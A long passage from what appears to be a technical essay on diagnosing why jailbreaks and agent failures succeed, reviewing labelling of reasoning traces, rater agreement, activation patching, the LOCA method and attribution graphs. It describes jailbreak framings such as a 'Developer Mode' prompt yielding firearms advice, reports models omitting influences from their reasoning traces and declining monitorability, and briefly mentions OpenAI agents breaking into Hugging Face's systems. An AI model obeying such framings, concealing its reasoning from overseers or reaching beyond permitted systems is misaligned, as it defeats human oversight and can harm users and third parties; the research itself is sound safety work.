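
| Model | Harmful answers without reasoning | Harmful answers with reasoning |
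|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Reasoning made all three models less safe, which supports the idea that models sometimes talk themselves into answering. But they gave many harmful answers without any reasoning at all. Suppose that reasoning never prevents a harmful answer. The share of failures that would not have happened without it is then

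(rate with reasoning − rate without) / (rate with reasoning)

For Qwen3-32B this share is 10.6 / 41.5, or about 26%, and for Qwen3-14B it is about 9%. The true shares are higher if reasoning also prevents some harmful answers, but finding out by how much would require paired results for each prompt. Still, many of these models' self-jailbreaks might have happened anyway, with the trace supplying a justification.

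The label combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the model recognised the harm but didn't act on it, which the traces support fairly well. The second is that the model's reasoning overrode that recognition. The comparison of the model with and without reasoning is better evidence for this second claim than the label is.

The paper's repair doesn't settle whether self-jailbreak caused the failures either. The researchers rewrote the later stages of the traces so that they led to safe answers, then trained the models on them. Harmful compliance on WildJailbreak fell from 35.2% to 3.2% in Qwen3-32B. But training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples that doesn't target self-jailbreak, also lowered it, to 16.8%. The targeted method worked better, but it used about 14 times as many examples.

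### What a trace leaves out

Anyone who labels failures by reading traces has to assume that the traces include what caused the failure. In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of this assumption on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers asked the models exam-style questions and included a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning should have included the hint. On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and R1 in 39%.

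The test is good because the experimenters inserted the hint and can see what the model answers without it, so they know the cause before they read the trace. Someone reading the trace of a jailbreak has no known cause to check it against.

Later results qualify the earlier findings but don't refute them. Newer Claude models still follow wrong hints, but less often. Across thirty models, traces were more likely to include an acknowledgement of a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. The original figure for R1 has been hard to reproduce, partly because it depends on which model reads the traces. Claude 3 Opus finds far fewer acknowledgements than Claude Opus 4.8 does in the same text. Many recent models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so a reader can't tell whether something missing from the summary was also missing from the full reasoning.

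Newer models can disclose less than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints relatively often but rarely mention them, whereas GPT-5 was fairly open about following them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, roughly how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A labelling method that worked on one model therefore needs rechecking on its successor.

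It is unclear how far the hint results apply to jailbreaks. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing any reasoning, so it has little need to mention the hint. It may need to write down more of its reasoning to plan a long or difficult task.

Omissions from traces could make self-jailbreak labels inaccurate in two ways. If traces often leave out things that influenced the model, then a trace that doesn't mention the risk is weak evidence that the model missed it. Some of the 6.3% of R1's failures labelled as harm misidentification could be cases in which the model registered the harm but didn't write it down, so the 93.7% could underestimate how often R1 recognised the harm. A trace could also leave out whatever led the model to answer, such as an assigned character or a demand for a fixed format, and a reader would then attribute the failure to the written reasoning instead.

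### When a label only renames the behaviour

Some labels sound like causes but are defined by the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied how nine models responded to pressure to change correct answers to factual questions. After each correct answer, the model received eight challenges in random order, ranging from "Are you sure?" to insults and claims of expertise.

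The researchers attributed the resulting failures to five causes. The first four in the table depend on the kind of message that came before the answer changed. The last column divides each count by the number of messages that could receive that label.

| Label | Messages that define it | Times assigned | Per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | Simple questioning, plain disagreement | 338 | 169 |
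| Social conformity | Claimed expertise, claimed consensus, false agreement | 337 | 112 |
| Emotional susceptibility | Emotional appeal, rudeness | 278 | 139 |
| Suggestion hijacking | A suggested wrong answer | 155 | 155 |
| Reasoning fatigue | None (defined by the pattern of answers) | 239 | – |

Li and colleagues conclude that self-doubt and social conformity are the dominant causes and that suggestion hijacking is the rarest. But they assign three of the eight messages to social conformity and only one to suggestion hijacking. When failures are counted per message, suggestion hijacking ranks second and social conformity last. The grouping is also debatable, since the "false agreement" message suggests a wrong answer, just as the suggestion hijacking message does.

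The definition of self-doubt includes hedging language in the model's reasoning, which would be some evidence of doubt. However, for all nine models, the counts for the first four labels add up exactly to the number of conversations in which the model abandoned its correct answer. Each of those conversations seems to have received one label based on the message before the change. If so, the self-doubt label means little more than that the model gave in after someone questioned its answer.

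The same problem is clearer with reasoning fatigue. This label is supposed to mean that a model's reasoning deteriorates in later rounds, but the researchers assign it from the pattern of answers. In 94 conversations, Claude 4.5 switched between right and wrong answers at least three times, and it received 94 fatigue labels. Li and colleagues call this an almost exact match and say it confirms that switching reflects degraded reasoning. The two counts are identical for all nine models, as we would expect if the researchers had counted the same conversations twice under different names, so the match can't confirm anything about the cause.

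The double counting also affects the main result. The counts for the five labels add up to 1,347, but only 1,108 conversations contained a change of answer. Self-doubt and social conformity make up 50% of the labels and 61% of the conversations.

Fatigue could still be real, and it is easy to test because the study presented the challenges in random order. One could compare how often the same message changed a model's answer in the second round and in the eighth. If fatigue is real, the message should work more often in the eighth. To rule out the effect of the earlier challenges, one could also put seven harmless exchanges before the first challenge. If the length of the conversation alone causes fatigue, the model should still give in more often than it does early in a conversation.

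Jailbreak labels warrant the same suspicion. If readers choose "identity override" whenever a prompt assigns a character and the model complies, counting these labels can't show that the character affected whether the model complied.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

An agent that uses tools may take dozens of steps before it fails, so a reader has to identify the decisive step as well as the kind of mistake. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) collected 170 failed runs on tasks such as handling retail orders, diagnosing cloud outages and browsing the web. Few of these failures involve an attacker, but finding the decisive step is the same problem when an agent reads a hidden command early in a task and leaks a file much later.

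The researchers define the critical failure as the first one the agent doesn't recover from. Annotators marked every failure in a run, chose the critical one, and gave it one of nine labels, such as inventing information or misreading a tool's output. Annotating a run took more than 20 minutes on average. Choosing the first visible mistake would have been quicker, but it would often have been wrong. In one run from an earlier dataset, annotators had marked an error as decisive although the agent later got around it by switching tools.

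A single run can't fully show whether a failure was unrecoverable, because the same agent might recover on another attempt. A tester could restart the agent several times from just before the suspected step and several times from just after it. If the agent usually succeeds from the earlier point and usually fails from the later one, that is good evidence that the step made the failure unrecoverable.

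To automate the work, Barke and colleagues built a system that writes rules a run should satisfy. For example, the number of products an agent reports must match the number in the tool's output. The system checks each step against the rules and passes the violations to a language model, which picks the critical step and a label or answers "inconclusive". Its labels matched the human ones in 46–66% of runs, depending on the kind of task, compared with 31–59% for a language model that was given only the run and the list of labels.

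Some of its errors came from confusing a consequence with a cause. In one run, an agent based its plan on the false assumption that it had downloaded a document. A safety filter blocked the agent at step 51, and the system attributed the failure to the filter, although the run had already gone wrong by then. Someone explaining a multi-turn jailbreak could make the same mistake by attributing it to the last message before the harmful answer when the decisive change came in the first turn.

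Labelling failures by reading transcripts is less reliable when the records are longer. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that language models tend to settle on the first plausible explanation and leave much of the evidence unread. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators had to go through more than 70,000 messages and files, and repeated readings revealed evidence that earlier ones had missed.

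As a simple remedy, the researchers told each model three times after its diagnosis to challenge that diagnosis and look for evidence it hadn't read. They tested this on 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens, and scored the diagnoses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed labels. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.471 to 0.608, but reached only 0.479 when it was just asked to reconsider. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 and gained just as much with either prompt, so the search for new evidence can't fully explain the gains.

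The extra turns lowered scores on short records. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 to 0.437 on a set of runs with a median length of 2,400 tokens. The model had presumably read everything the first time, so the request to look again led it to abandon correct answers, as the challenges did in Li and colleagues' study.

Voting didn't help either. On a set of medium-length records, a majority vote over four independent diagnoses by Opus 4.8 scored 0.430, while a single diagnosis scored 0.482. A panel of four different models scored 0.431. One likely reason is that the diagnoses miss the same evidence, in which case adding more of them only makes the mistake look better supported.

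Some of the failures weren't the agent's fault. For example, a grader might test for something the instructions never asked for. Opus 4.8 identified only 5% of these faulty tests on its first reading and 50% after one more turn. Anyone labelling jailbreaks faces a similar risk when a grader has wrongly flagged a reply as harmful, because a reader asked for the cause of a failure will tend to find one.

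Raj and colleagues caution that the reasoning of many agents is hidden, so the real cause of a failure may lie in a step nobody can read. They also suspect that the categories overlap and that some of the human labels are wrong.

### How far readers agree

Researchers often defend their labels by showing that two readers chose the same ones. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

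κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 when the readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Suppose two people label the same 100 jailbreaks and agree on 70 of them. They use the three labels in these proportions:

| Label | Reader A | Reader B | Both by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm recognised | 60% | 55% | 33% |
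| Harm not recognised | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Undetermined | 15% | 15% | 2.25% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 42.75% |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two before it. For example, if both readers picked labels at random in these proportions, they would both choose "harm recognised" in 0.60 × 0.55, or 33%, of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.4275) / (1 − 0.4275), or about 0.48, which means that the readers' 70% agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

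Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. If two readers each assign the label "self-jailbreak" to a random 94% of failures, they will still agree about 89% of the time. Raw agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.11.

Published figures for agreement between annotators vary. Barke and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.89 between pairs of annotators, based on 30 runs. Human annotators using MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which groups of cooperating agents fail, reached 0.88 after its developers had refined it over several rounds. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that a language model applying MAST agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.77. In that paper's own use of MAST, agreement on the main label was 87.5%, not corrected for chance.

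Other groups have found agreement harder to reach. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduces MAST to four categories. Its three annotators practised on examples beforehand, yet their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two readers) was only 0.62 for the main category. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had properly grounded what they told each other, for instance by confirming a count before relying on it, and reached a kappa of 0.398. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different language models can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given identical inputs and definitions.

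The highest figures come from people who developed or revised the taxonomy as they went along. Barke and colleagues, for example, drew their 30 runs from the kinds of task they had used to write their categories. Such figures show that a small group can learn to apply the definitions consistently, but a newcomer using the same list shouldn't expect to do as well.

High agreement between labellers also doesn't show that their labels are correct. Two people who follow the rule "if the answers switch back and forth, choose fatigue" will agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, even if fatigue caused none of the switching.

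### A protocol for labelling

Labelling is still worth doing because it can show which failures look alike and which causes are worth testing with an experiment. A few precautions make the results much easier to trust.

Two readers should independently label every failure, or at least a large random sample. They shouldn't see the dataset's name for the attack technique, since seeing "role-play" would almost certainly lead them to choose the label "identity override". They should record the passage that supports each label. The researchers should calculate kappa before the readers discuss their disagreements, because a kappa calculated afterwards will be too high.

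Readers should be free to give a failure several labels, as the working list allows. Researchers can then treat each label as a yes-or-no question and report its kappa, which also shows which definitions need work. Choosing the main label is a separate judgment that the transcript may not support.

Labellers must be able to answer "undetermined". Otherwise, they put doubtful cases under the broadest label. In Barke and colleagues' study, a language model that had only a checklist used the label for failing to follow instructions or the plan as a catch-all. The share of undetermined cases is also a useful result, and a study that reports no undetermined cases has probably forced some choices.

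Finally, researchers have to check a sample by experiment, including failures that did not receive the label. Suppose readers attribute 200 of 1,000 jailbreaks to an assigned character. The researchers randomly pick 40 of these and 40 of the other 800, replace the character in each with neutral text, and run both versions several times. Refusals return in 26 of the 40 labelled cases and 5 of the 40 others.

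Scaled up to all 1,000 failures, the sample results imply that the character made a difference in about 130 of the 200 labelled failures and about 100 of the other 800. About a third of the readers' labels were therefore wrong, and the readers missed more than four in ten of the failures in which the character mattered, even though their total of 200 was close to the estimated 230. Anyone who used the labels to choose examples for further training would often choose the wrong ones. These estimates are rough because the samples are small, and the share of correct labels could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

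## Undoing a suspected cause inside the model

A label such as "harm recognised but not acted on" is a claim about what happened inside the model. Anyone who has the model's parameters can test it by changing the suspected activations and checking whether the model then refuses. The most direct way is activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another.

### Activation patching, step by step

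The method needs a plain request that the model refuses and an adversarial version that it answers.

1. Run the model on the plain request and save the activations at every layer and token.
2. Run it on the adversarial version and record how it begins its reply.
3. Run the adversarial version again, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one token with those saved from the plain request. The later layers then work from the altered activations.
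4. Check whether the model now refuses, and repeat for other layers and tokens.

A simple score for each patch is the share of the lost refusal that it brings back:

share restored = (patched − adversarial) / (plain − adversarial)

Each term is the probability that the model begins with a refusal. If that probability is 95% for the plain request, 5% for the adversarial version and 50% after the patch, the patch reverses half of the drop caused by the framing.

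Some patches restore refusal without showing why the model failed. For instance, copying the final layer's activations at the last token from a run where the model refused transfers the decision to refuse, regardless of how the adversarial prompt prevented it. A patch is informative only if it is narrow or is applied early enough that the model still has to compute whether to refuse.

One way to narrow a patch is to copy only the part of the activations that lies along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

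h′ = h_adv − (v · h_adv) v + (v · h_plain) v

If h_adv is (3, 4), h_plain is (7, 1) and v is (1, 0), the result is (7, 4). The first number now comes from the plain request, and the second is unchanged.

When researchers add a refusal direction, as in several earlier experiments, they have to choose how much to add. With patching, the amount comes from the model's activations on a real prompt, so an unrealistically large change is less likely. But the patched run still mixes activations from two prompts, and that mixture might never occur in an ordinary run.

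Patching is straightforward when two prompts differ by one word, because each token has an obvious counterpart. It is harder when a jailbreak is hundreds of tokens longer than the plain request. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, split the input into three parts. They leave the text before the user's message unchanged, because it is the same in both runs. They match the labels after the message one to one, because these are also the same. For the message itself, they stretch the shorter version by repeating its activations. If the plain request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 600, each plain token supplies activations for 60 jailbreak tokens.

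They acknowledge that this matching is arbitrary. Matching the tokens of the user's text at random worked about as well. They guess that most tokens in a refused request carry similar safety information, so it hardly matters which one supplies the replacement. If so, we may learn from a successful patch where in the jailbreak a change was effective, but not which word of the plain request had been "lost".

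### The smallest change that restores refusal

Kumar and Ahuja use patching to explain one jailbreak at a time, because different prompts may work in different ways. Their method, LOCA, searches for a small set of changes that makes the model refuse a prompt it had answered.

People need to be able to interpret LOCA's changes, so it patches along the directions of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a very large set. Each feature has its own direction, and people work out what it represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. Each LOCA change alters one feature at one token.

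To judge a change, LOCA compares the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. Let p₀ be the probabilities after the plain request and p those after the jailbreak. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = the sum over all tokens w of p₀(w) × log(p₀(w) / p(w))

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart.

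Trying every change would take far too long. In one of Kumar and Ahuja's examples the prompt has more than 600 tokens and the features are numbered past 125,000, which makes tens of millions of candidates. LOCA therefore estimates the effect of each one:

d(i, v) = [slope of KL at token i along v] × [(h_plain − h_adv) · v]

The first bracket is how fast the divergence changes as the activations at token i move along feature v. The second is how far the patch would move them along v. If the slope is −0.5 and the patch moves the activations by 2 units, the estimated change in divergence is −1. If another feature has a slope of −2 but the patch moves the activations along it by only 0.1, the estimate is −0.2, so that feature ranks lower.

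LOCA makes the change with the most negative estimate, runs the rest of the model, and recalculates all the estimates before choosing the next change. Recalculating matters because changes interact. Two changes may each look useful but have the same effect, so the second adds nothing once the first is made. In Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81, and the estimates were least accurate in the earliest layers.

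Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' dataset, using only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the adversarial one. Restoring refusal in Llama took an average of about six to eight changes in an early layer. It took about nine in Gemma-3-27B, ten in Qwen3-8B and twelve in Gemma-2-2B, generally at later layers. Two earlier methods, adapted for the comparison, often failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes.

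Those methods average the slope over all tokens and choose all their changes at once. LOCA does neither, and removing these two improvements made it perform worse, so they probably explain much of its lead. The comparison also favours LOCA because it chooses changes that bring the first token closer to that of the plain request, and the main test of success is whether the first token matches. The other methods targeted different quantities.

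### What the first token misses

Matching the first token is a weak test of refusal because refusals often begin with "I", and so do other replies. In one of Kumar and Ahuja's failure cases, the model began by refusing and then answered under a second heading, as the prompt had instructed. In another, the prompt asked for numbered pieces, so the reply began with the Roman numeral I. LOCA can do little in such cases because the first token already matches before LOCA changes anything. The first word was the same for the plain and adversarial prompts in 10.0% of Llama's eligible pairs and 5.5% of Gemma-2's.

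*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues), which covers seven jailbreak methods and five models, also reports replies that begin with a refusal and then comply. In one example, an attention head associated with refusal was active while Llama-2-7B wrote its opening apology, but then weakened, and the model went on to help. Testing a repair only on the first token would miss this later compliance.

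Kumar and Ahuja graded full replies for 50 Llama cases, and LOCA left fewer harmful replies than the other methods at every layer. But they graded the replies after all 20 changes, so the result doesn't confirm that six changes are enough to produce a full refusal. The grader also checked only for harm, so gibberish would have counted as a success.

### Two explanations of one failure

In one example, Kumar and Ahuja applied LOCA to a jailbreak that got Llama to give advice on acquiring illegal firearms. The prompt told the model that it was in a privileged "Developer Mode". They ran LOCA at layer 11 and separately at layer 3. Either set of changes in this table was enough to restore refusal by the first-token test.

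| Layer | Where the change was made | Change in the feature | What usually activates the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Label that opens the assistant's turn | +1.50 | The same label after a harmful request |
| 11 | Punctuation late in the prompt | −1.48 | Requests for computer code |
| 3 | Part of a word about making up answers | −0.79 | Generic text, with no clear pattern |
| 3 | Label that opens the assistant's turn | −0.39 | Newsletters, cookies and logging in to websites |
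| 3 | Punctuation late in the prompt | −0.87 | Full stops in text about chemical companies |
| 3 | An earlier full stop | −1.20 | Full stops in text about chemical companies |
| 3 | Marker that ends the user's turn | +0.70 | The same marker after harmless questions |

At layer 11, a feature associated with harmful requests had weakened, and the "Developer Mode" framing had made the input look like a harmless coding task. Undoing both changes restored the refusal.

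The changes at layer 3 are much harder to interpret. The last one strengthens a feature associated with harmless questions, yet it is the one that makes the model refuse. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misinterpreted this feature. They read the first change as a sign that the model treated making up an answer as harmless, but they describe that feature as generic text with no clear pattern. So at least one of the five changes, and arguably two, has no sensible interpretation.

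Kumar and Ahuja observed directly that these changes restored refusal, by making them and running the model. The interpretation of the changes rests on separate evidence, because it depends on someone's summary of the texts that activate a feature. That summary can be wrong even when the patch works.

The two explanations may be compatible, since the model could turn the five differences at layer 3 into the two at layer 11. Both also include the opening label and the same late punctuation mark. Neither set is the single cause of the failure, so a report that attributes this jailbreak to two features would need to specify that they are at layer 11.

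An explanation isn't better just because it needs fewer patches. Kumar and Ahuja found that refusal generally took fewer patches at later layers, which makes sense because later activations are closer to the final decision. A single patch that copies the refusal itself would be the shortest explanation and the least useful.

Even within a layer, several sets of changes may work. For example, a model might refuse once some internal signal reaches 10, and a jailbreak might have lowered it to 6. If four possible changes would add 3, 2, 2 and 1, the 3 and the 1 together would restore refusal, and so would the two 2s. A search that always takes the largest remaining change would report only the 3 and one of the 2s, so readers wouldn't learn of the alternatives. When changes interact, such a search can also miss a smaller set. A tester can look for alternatives by excluding the first change that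 LOCA chose and running the search again. If an entirely different set restores refusal just as quickly, the first set was one of several ways to repair the failure.

### When disabling the suspects does nothing

An attempt to repair jailbreaks by removing suspicious features had no success at all. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared how Llama-2-7B processed 30 harmless prompts and 30 adversarial ones. An attribution graph is a map of the features that are active for a prompt, with links showing how much each one contributes to others further on. They estimated the strength of a link from feature a to feature b as

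link strength ≈ (how much b changes per unit of a) × (activation of a)

Four of the 30 adversarial prompts succeeded. For each one, the researchers set to zero the three strongest features that had newly appeared under attack. None of the four replies turned into a refusal.

Wagle and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks spread their effects over many features, and that other features compensate when some are disabled. This could be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The disabled features held only about 15% of the newly appeared activation. The researchers chose them because they were strongly active, but they may still have had little effect on the reply. The claim about compensation is based on a preliminary analysis that the researchers don't show.

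A bigger problem is that the clean prompt was a harmless request rather than the plain version of the harmful one. For example, one comparison paired a question about cooking techniques with a prompt that moved from cooking to chemistry to explosives. Many of the features that newly appear in the second prompt may just represent explosives. If so, removing them would take away the information a model needs to refuse.

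Disabling new features also can't restore something the jailbreak has suppressed. The first change at layer 11 in the firearms case strengthened a weakened feature, and that change can't be discovered by only setting features to zero. The four failed repairs therefore show little more than that these particular features weren't keeping the model from refusing.

The same study also looked for properties of the graphs that predict whether a jailbreak succeeds. It measured how much the graphs differed overall, how many features the attack suppressed, how many it added, and how much it changed the strongest paths through the graph. Only the last of these, which the researchers call path rerouting, had a significant correlation with success. For a path whose strength is the product of its links, the measure is

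rerouting = |strength under attack − strength in the clean prompt| / (strength in the clean prompt)

averaged over the 20 strongest paths.

The correlation was 0.461, with a p-value of 0.010. It would still be narrowly significant after a standard correction for testing four measures, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. But it is based on four successes and covers only the first six of the model's 32 layers. When the researchers extended the graphs to 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer significant. They attribute the drop to the tool that extracts the features, which reproduces some of the added layers poorly. But the tool also reproduced two of the original six layers poorly, capturing only 21% of the variation at one and 44% at the other. On another 500 pairs with unrelated topics, the measure was zero every time because the two graphs had no paths in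 common.

Path rerouting may still prove useful for prompts that drift from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Among 11 such prompts, the four that succeeded all scored at least 0.88, and the seven that failed all scored at most 0.67. The researchers picked out this group after seeing the results, so the pattern needs testing on new prompts. They also never edited a path, so we don't know whether rerouting helps a jailbreak succeed or only occurs alongside success.

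### Where an edit works and where the fault lies

Patching studies often try to locate a behaviour in particular layers, and they can reach quite different answers. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026) points to the late layers, and within them to the multilayer perceptrons rather than attention. Zhao, Li and Sun's survey of causal methods reports that safety mechanisms sit mainly in layers 2 to 12.

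Ganguli and Moraffah paired plain harmful requests with nearly identical harmless ones, and patched activations from the harmless run into the harmful run. They tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their measure of a component's effect is

effect = (distance between the harmful and harmless runs) − (distance after the patch)

where distance is the total difference between the two sets of next-token probabilities. A positive effect means that the patch made the harmful run's output more like the harmless one's.

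This experiment used no jailbreaks, and its harmful requests were ones that a model is meant to refuse. A large effect therefore shows where harmful and harmless requests come to produce different outputs, but not why an adversarial prompt succeeds. The difference may not even concern safety. In one example, the researchers patched a request for a book tutorial into a request for a bomb tutorial, and the most likely next token changed from "calor" to "shelter". They interpret this as bypassing the model's safeguards, but neither token looks like the start of a refusal or a tutorial. They also tried steering the late layers towards harmlessness as a defence, which improved results by only about 4%.

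The disagreement over layers may come largely from differences in method. The tests in Zhao, Li and Sun's survey include setting neurons to zero, which removes information, while Ganguli and Moraffah replaced information. If a signal of harm forms early and is passed along until the model chooses a word, removing it early and replacing it late can both change the reply. LOCA could restore refusal at several depths in the same Llama model. An edit can therefore work at a layer other than the one where the signal first went wrong.

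Results from He et al. suggest which edits should work on which jailbreaks, though they didn't try any edits. They measured how strongly each attention head's output favours a refusing word over an agreeing one. In Llama-2-7B, one head stood out for favouring refusal and another for favouring agreement. The table gives the average activity of these two heads, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's normal level for harmful requests and the agreement head's normal level for harmless ones.

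| Input | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Nested fictional scenes | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Template found by automatic mutation | 0.07 | 0.28 |

He et al. conclude that all jailbreaks suppress refusal components and strengthen agreement components. In this model, though, the suffix barely changed the refusal head, and the mutated template barely changed the agreement head. If these heads matter, patching in the refusal head's output from the plain request should help against the nested scenes but not against the suffix, because there is almost nothing to restore.

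Across the five models, the shift in these heads correlated at 0.64 to 0.79 with a probe's tendency to classify the jailbreak as safe. Both measurements come from the same model's activations on the same prompts, so some correlation is expected, and it doesn't show that either causes the other.

### What restored refusal proves

A strong enough push towards refusal will stop a jailbreak whatever made it succeed, so stopping one this way doesn't show why the jailbreak worked. Similarly, a driver can stop a car with a stuck accelerator by braking hard, even though the brakes weren't the problem. Arditi and colleagues could make models refuse even harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, so the same push would probably also stop many jailbreaks.

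The same edit inside a model can repair two jailbreaks that work in different ways. Suppose one jailbreak hides the harm, and the other leaves it visible but demands a report in a fixed format. Each lowers the model's overall tendency to refuse from 12 to 4, and the model refuses only at 10 or above. An edit that adds 6 makes the model refuse both prompts, so the shared repair doesn't show that the two failures had the same cause.

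If the model refuses again after the edit, then the edit was enough to prevent this failure, and the later layers could still produce a refusal when given the right activations. In the firearms case, this means the jailbreak had not disabled the part of Llama after layer 11, which is evidence against the explanation that the last layers had lost the ability to refuse.

Going further requires showing that the edit reverses what the jailbreak did. LOCA has an advantage here because it takes its replacement values from the plain request, so it can't push a feature beyond the value the model computed for that request. But LOCA selects changes for their effect on the reply, so it may report a feature that the jailbreak altered only slightly, because the reply is very sensitive to it, and miss a much larger alteration elsewhere.

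### Checking the repair

The tester first checks whether the model still answers harmless requests. To do this, they put a matched harmless request in the same adversarial framing and repeat the patch. This check matters because one of Chowdhury and colleagues' edits to the roleplay assignment restored refusals in Gemma partly by making it refuse nearly everything.

The replacement values for this check should come from the plain version of the *harmless* request. Values from the harmful request might insert a real harm signal, and the model would then be right to refuse. With values from the harmless request, undoing the framing should leave the model willing to help. If it refuses, the patch is probably disrupting the model or pushing it towards refusal in general. Kumar and Ahuja report no test on harmless requests, so we don't know how LOCA's changes would perform on them.

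A second check compares the edit with random changes of the same size. In Ball and colleagues' study, such random changes stopped a good share of jailbreaks. But a few random changes would be too easy for a method like LOCA to beat, because LOCA picks the best of tens of millions of candidates, and the best of so many could restore refusal even if the features meant nothing. A fairer control would run the same search over random directions instead of learned features. If that search needed 15 changes where the features needed six, the features would be capturing something real about the failure. If it also needed six, the result would reflect the search more than the features. The random matching of tokens described earlier doesn't settle this, because it changed the source of the replacement values but kept the same features.

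The third check runs the transfer in reverse. The tester gives the model the plain request, which it normally refuses, and copies in the suspected activations from the jailbreak run. If the model now answers, those activations are enough to produce the failure without the rest of the adversarial prompt. An answer is less likely than a refusal to be an accident, because disrupting the model can stop a harmful answer but is unlikely to produce a coherent one. The tester should ideally copy the activations at the labels after the user's text, since these labels are identical in both runs.

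If the reverse transfer fails, the suspected change may still have contributed. The jailbreak might work only when that change is combined with something else, such as an instruction to begin by agreeing. The tester can add the other parts of the framing one at a time and see when the transfer starts to work.

Repairs also need testing on cases that weren't used to choose them. This is harder with LOCA because it fits each explanation to a single prompt, and its search uses the output it is trying to change. A researcher can still apply the two changes from layer 11 to other harmful requests in the same "Developer Mode" prompt, or to a light rewording of the original. If the changes restore refusal in 18 of 20 new cases, they probably reflect how the framing works. If they work in only two, they explain one run of the model, which may be all someone wanted to know but is a poor basis for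 changing how the model is trained.

Finally, a failed repair may not rule out the suspected cause, because when one component is disabled, a backup sometimes takes over. Suppose two attention heads each add 5 to a model's tendency to answer, and the model answers whenever the total is at least 5. Disabling either head alone leaves the total at 5, so each looks irrelevant. The model refuses only when both are disabled.

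In that example, both heads were active from the start. A backup can also become active only after the first component is disabled, and Wagle and colleagues suspect this kind of compensation. To distinguish the two cases, the tester can record the other components' values before disabling anything, then hold them at those values during the edit. If disabling the first component now restores refusal, the others had been compensating. If it still does nothing, the others may already have been doing the same job, or the first component may never have mattered. Disabling the first component and the suspected backups together would help distinguish these last two possibilities.

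### Repairs from outside the model

Someone without access to activations can still try a repair, such as adding a warning to the prompt or checking the reply before the user sees it. These repairs can work very well, but their success is even weaker evidence of what caused the failure.

Kariyappa and Suh tested three of them on the long conversations in which models stopped following the system's rules about format and wording. The simplest adds a fixed reminder of the instruction hierarchy after the user's conflicting message. The second has the model check the input for a conflict, then names that conflict before the model writes its reply again. The third has the model check its drafted reply before releasing it. The fixed reminder cut non-compliance sharply, the input check cut it further, and the draft check cut it most, by 81–99% across the three models.

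The monitor can catch a draft that breaks the rule whether the model failed at identifying the instruction, resolving the conflict or writing the reply. A success rate near 100% is therefore compatible with any mixture of these three failures, and does not show that the models' real problem was a failure to check their work.

The differences between repairs are more informative. If a model had already noted the conflict in its reasoning and resolved it correctly, telling it about the conflict should add little, while checking its draft should still help. One could therefore compare the two monitors on only the failures that Kariyappa and Suh's method assigns to the last stage. If telling the model about the conflict repaired these failures as well as checking the draft did, either the labels would be wrong or the message would be helping in some other way, perhaps by repeating the rule close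 to where the model starts writing.

Some of the benefit may also come from having a second try. If a model breaks a rule on 30% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a perfect monitor that discards every bad draft and requests one more, without saying what was wrong, would reduce failures to 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%, a 70% reduction. Retrying would not have helped in Kariyappa and Suh's most extreme case, where Gemma never obeyed the system's rule after eight inserted exchanges. For less consistent failures, the monitor should be compared with one that asks for a new draft without giving a reason.

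## Deciding whether one cause can be named

Suppose a tester removes the fictional scenario from a jailbreak, and the model refuses. The tester then restores the scenario and removes the instructions about the answer's format, and the model refuses again. The scenario and the format instructions can both be causes of the original failure, because a failure can have more than one cause.

### What "the cause" could mean

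Both tests apply the but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. *Causation* (Lewis, 1973) gives the best-known philosophical account built on this idea. In that account, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. For example, a working barometer's reading depends on the air pressure, because the reading would have been different if the pressure had been different. One event causes another if a chain of such dependences links them. If d depends on c and e depends on d, then c caused e, even if e would have happened without c.

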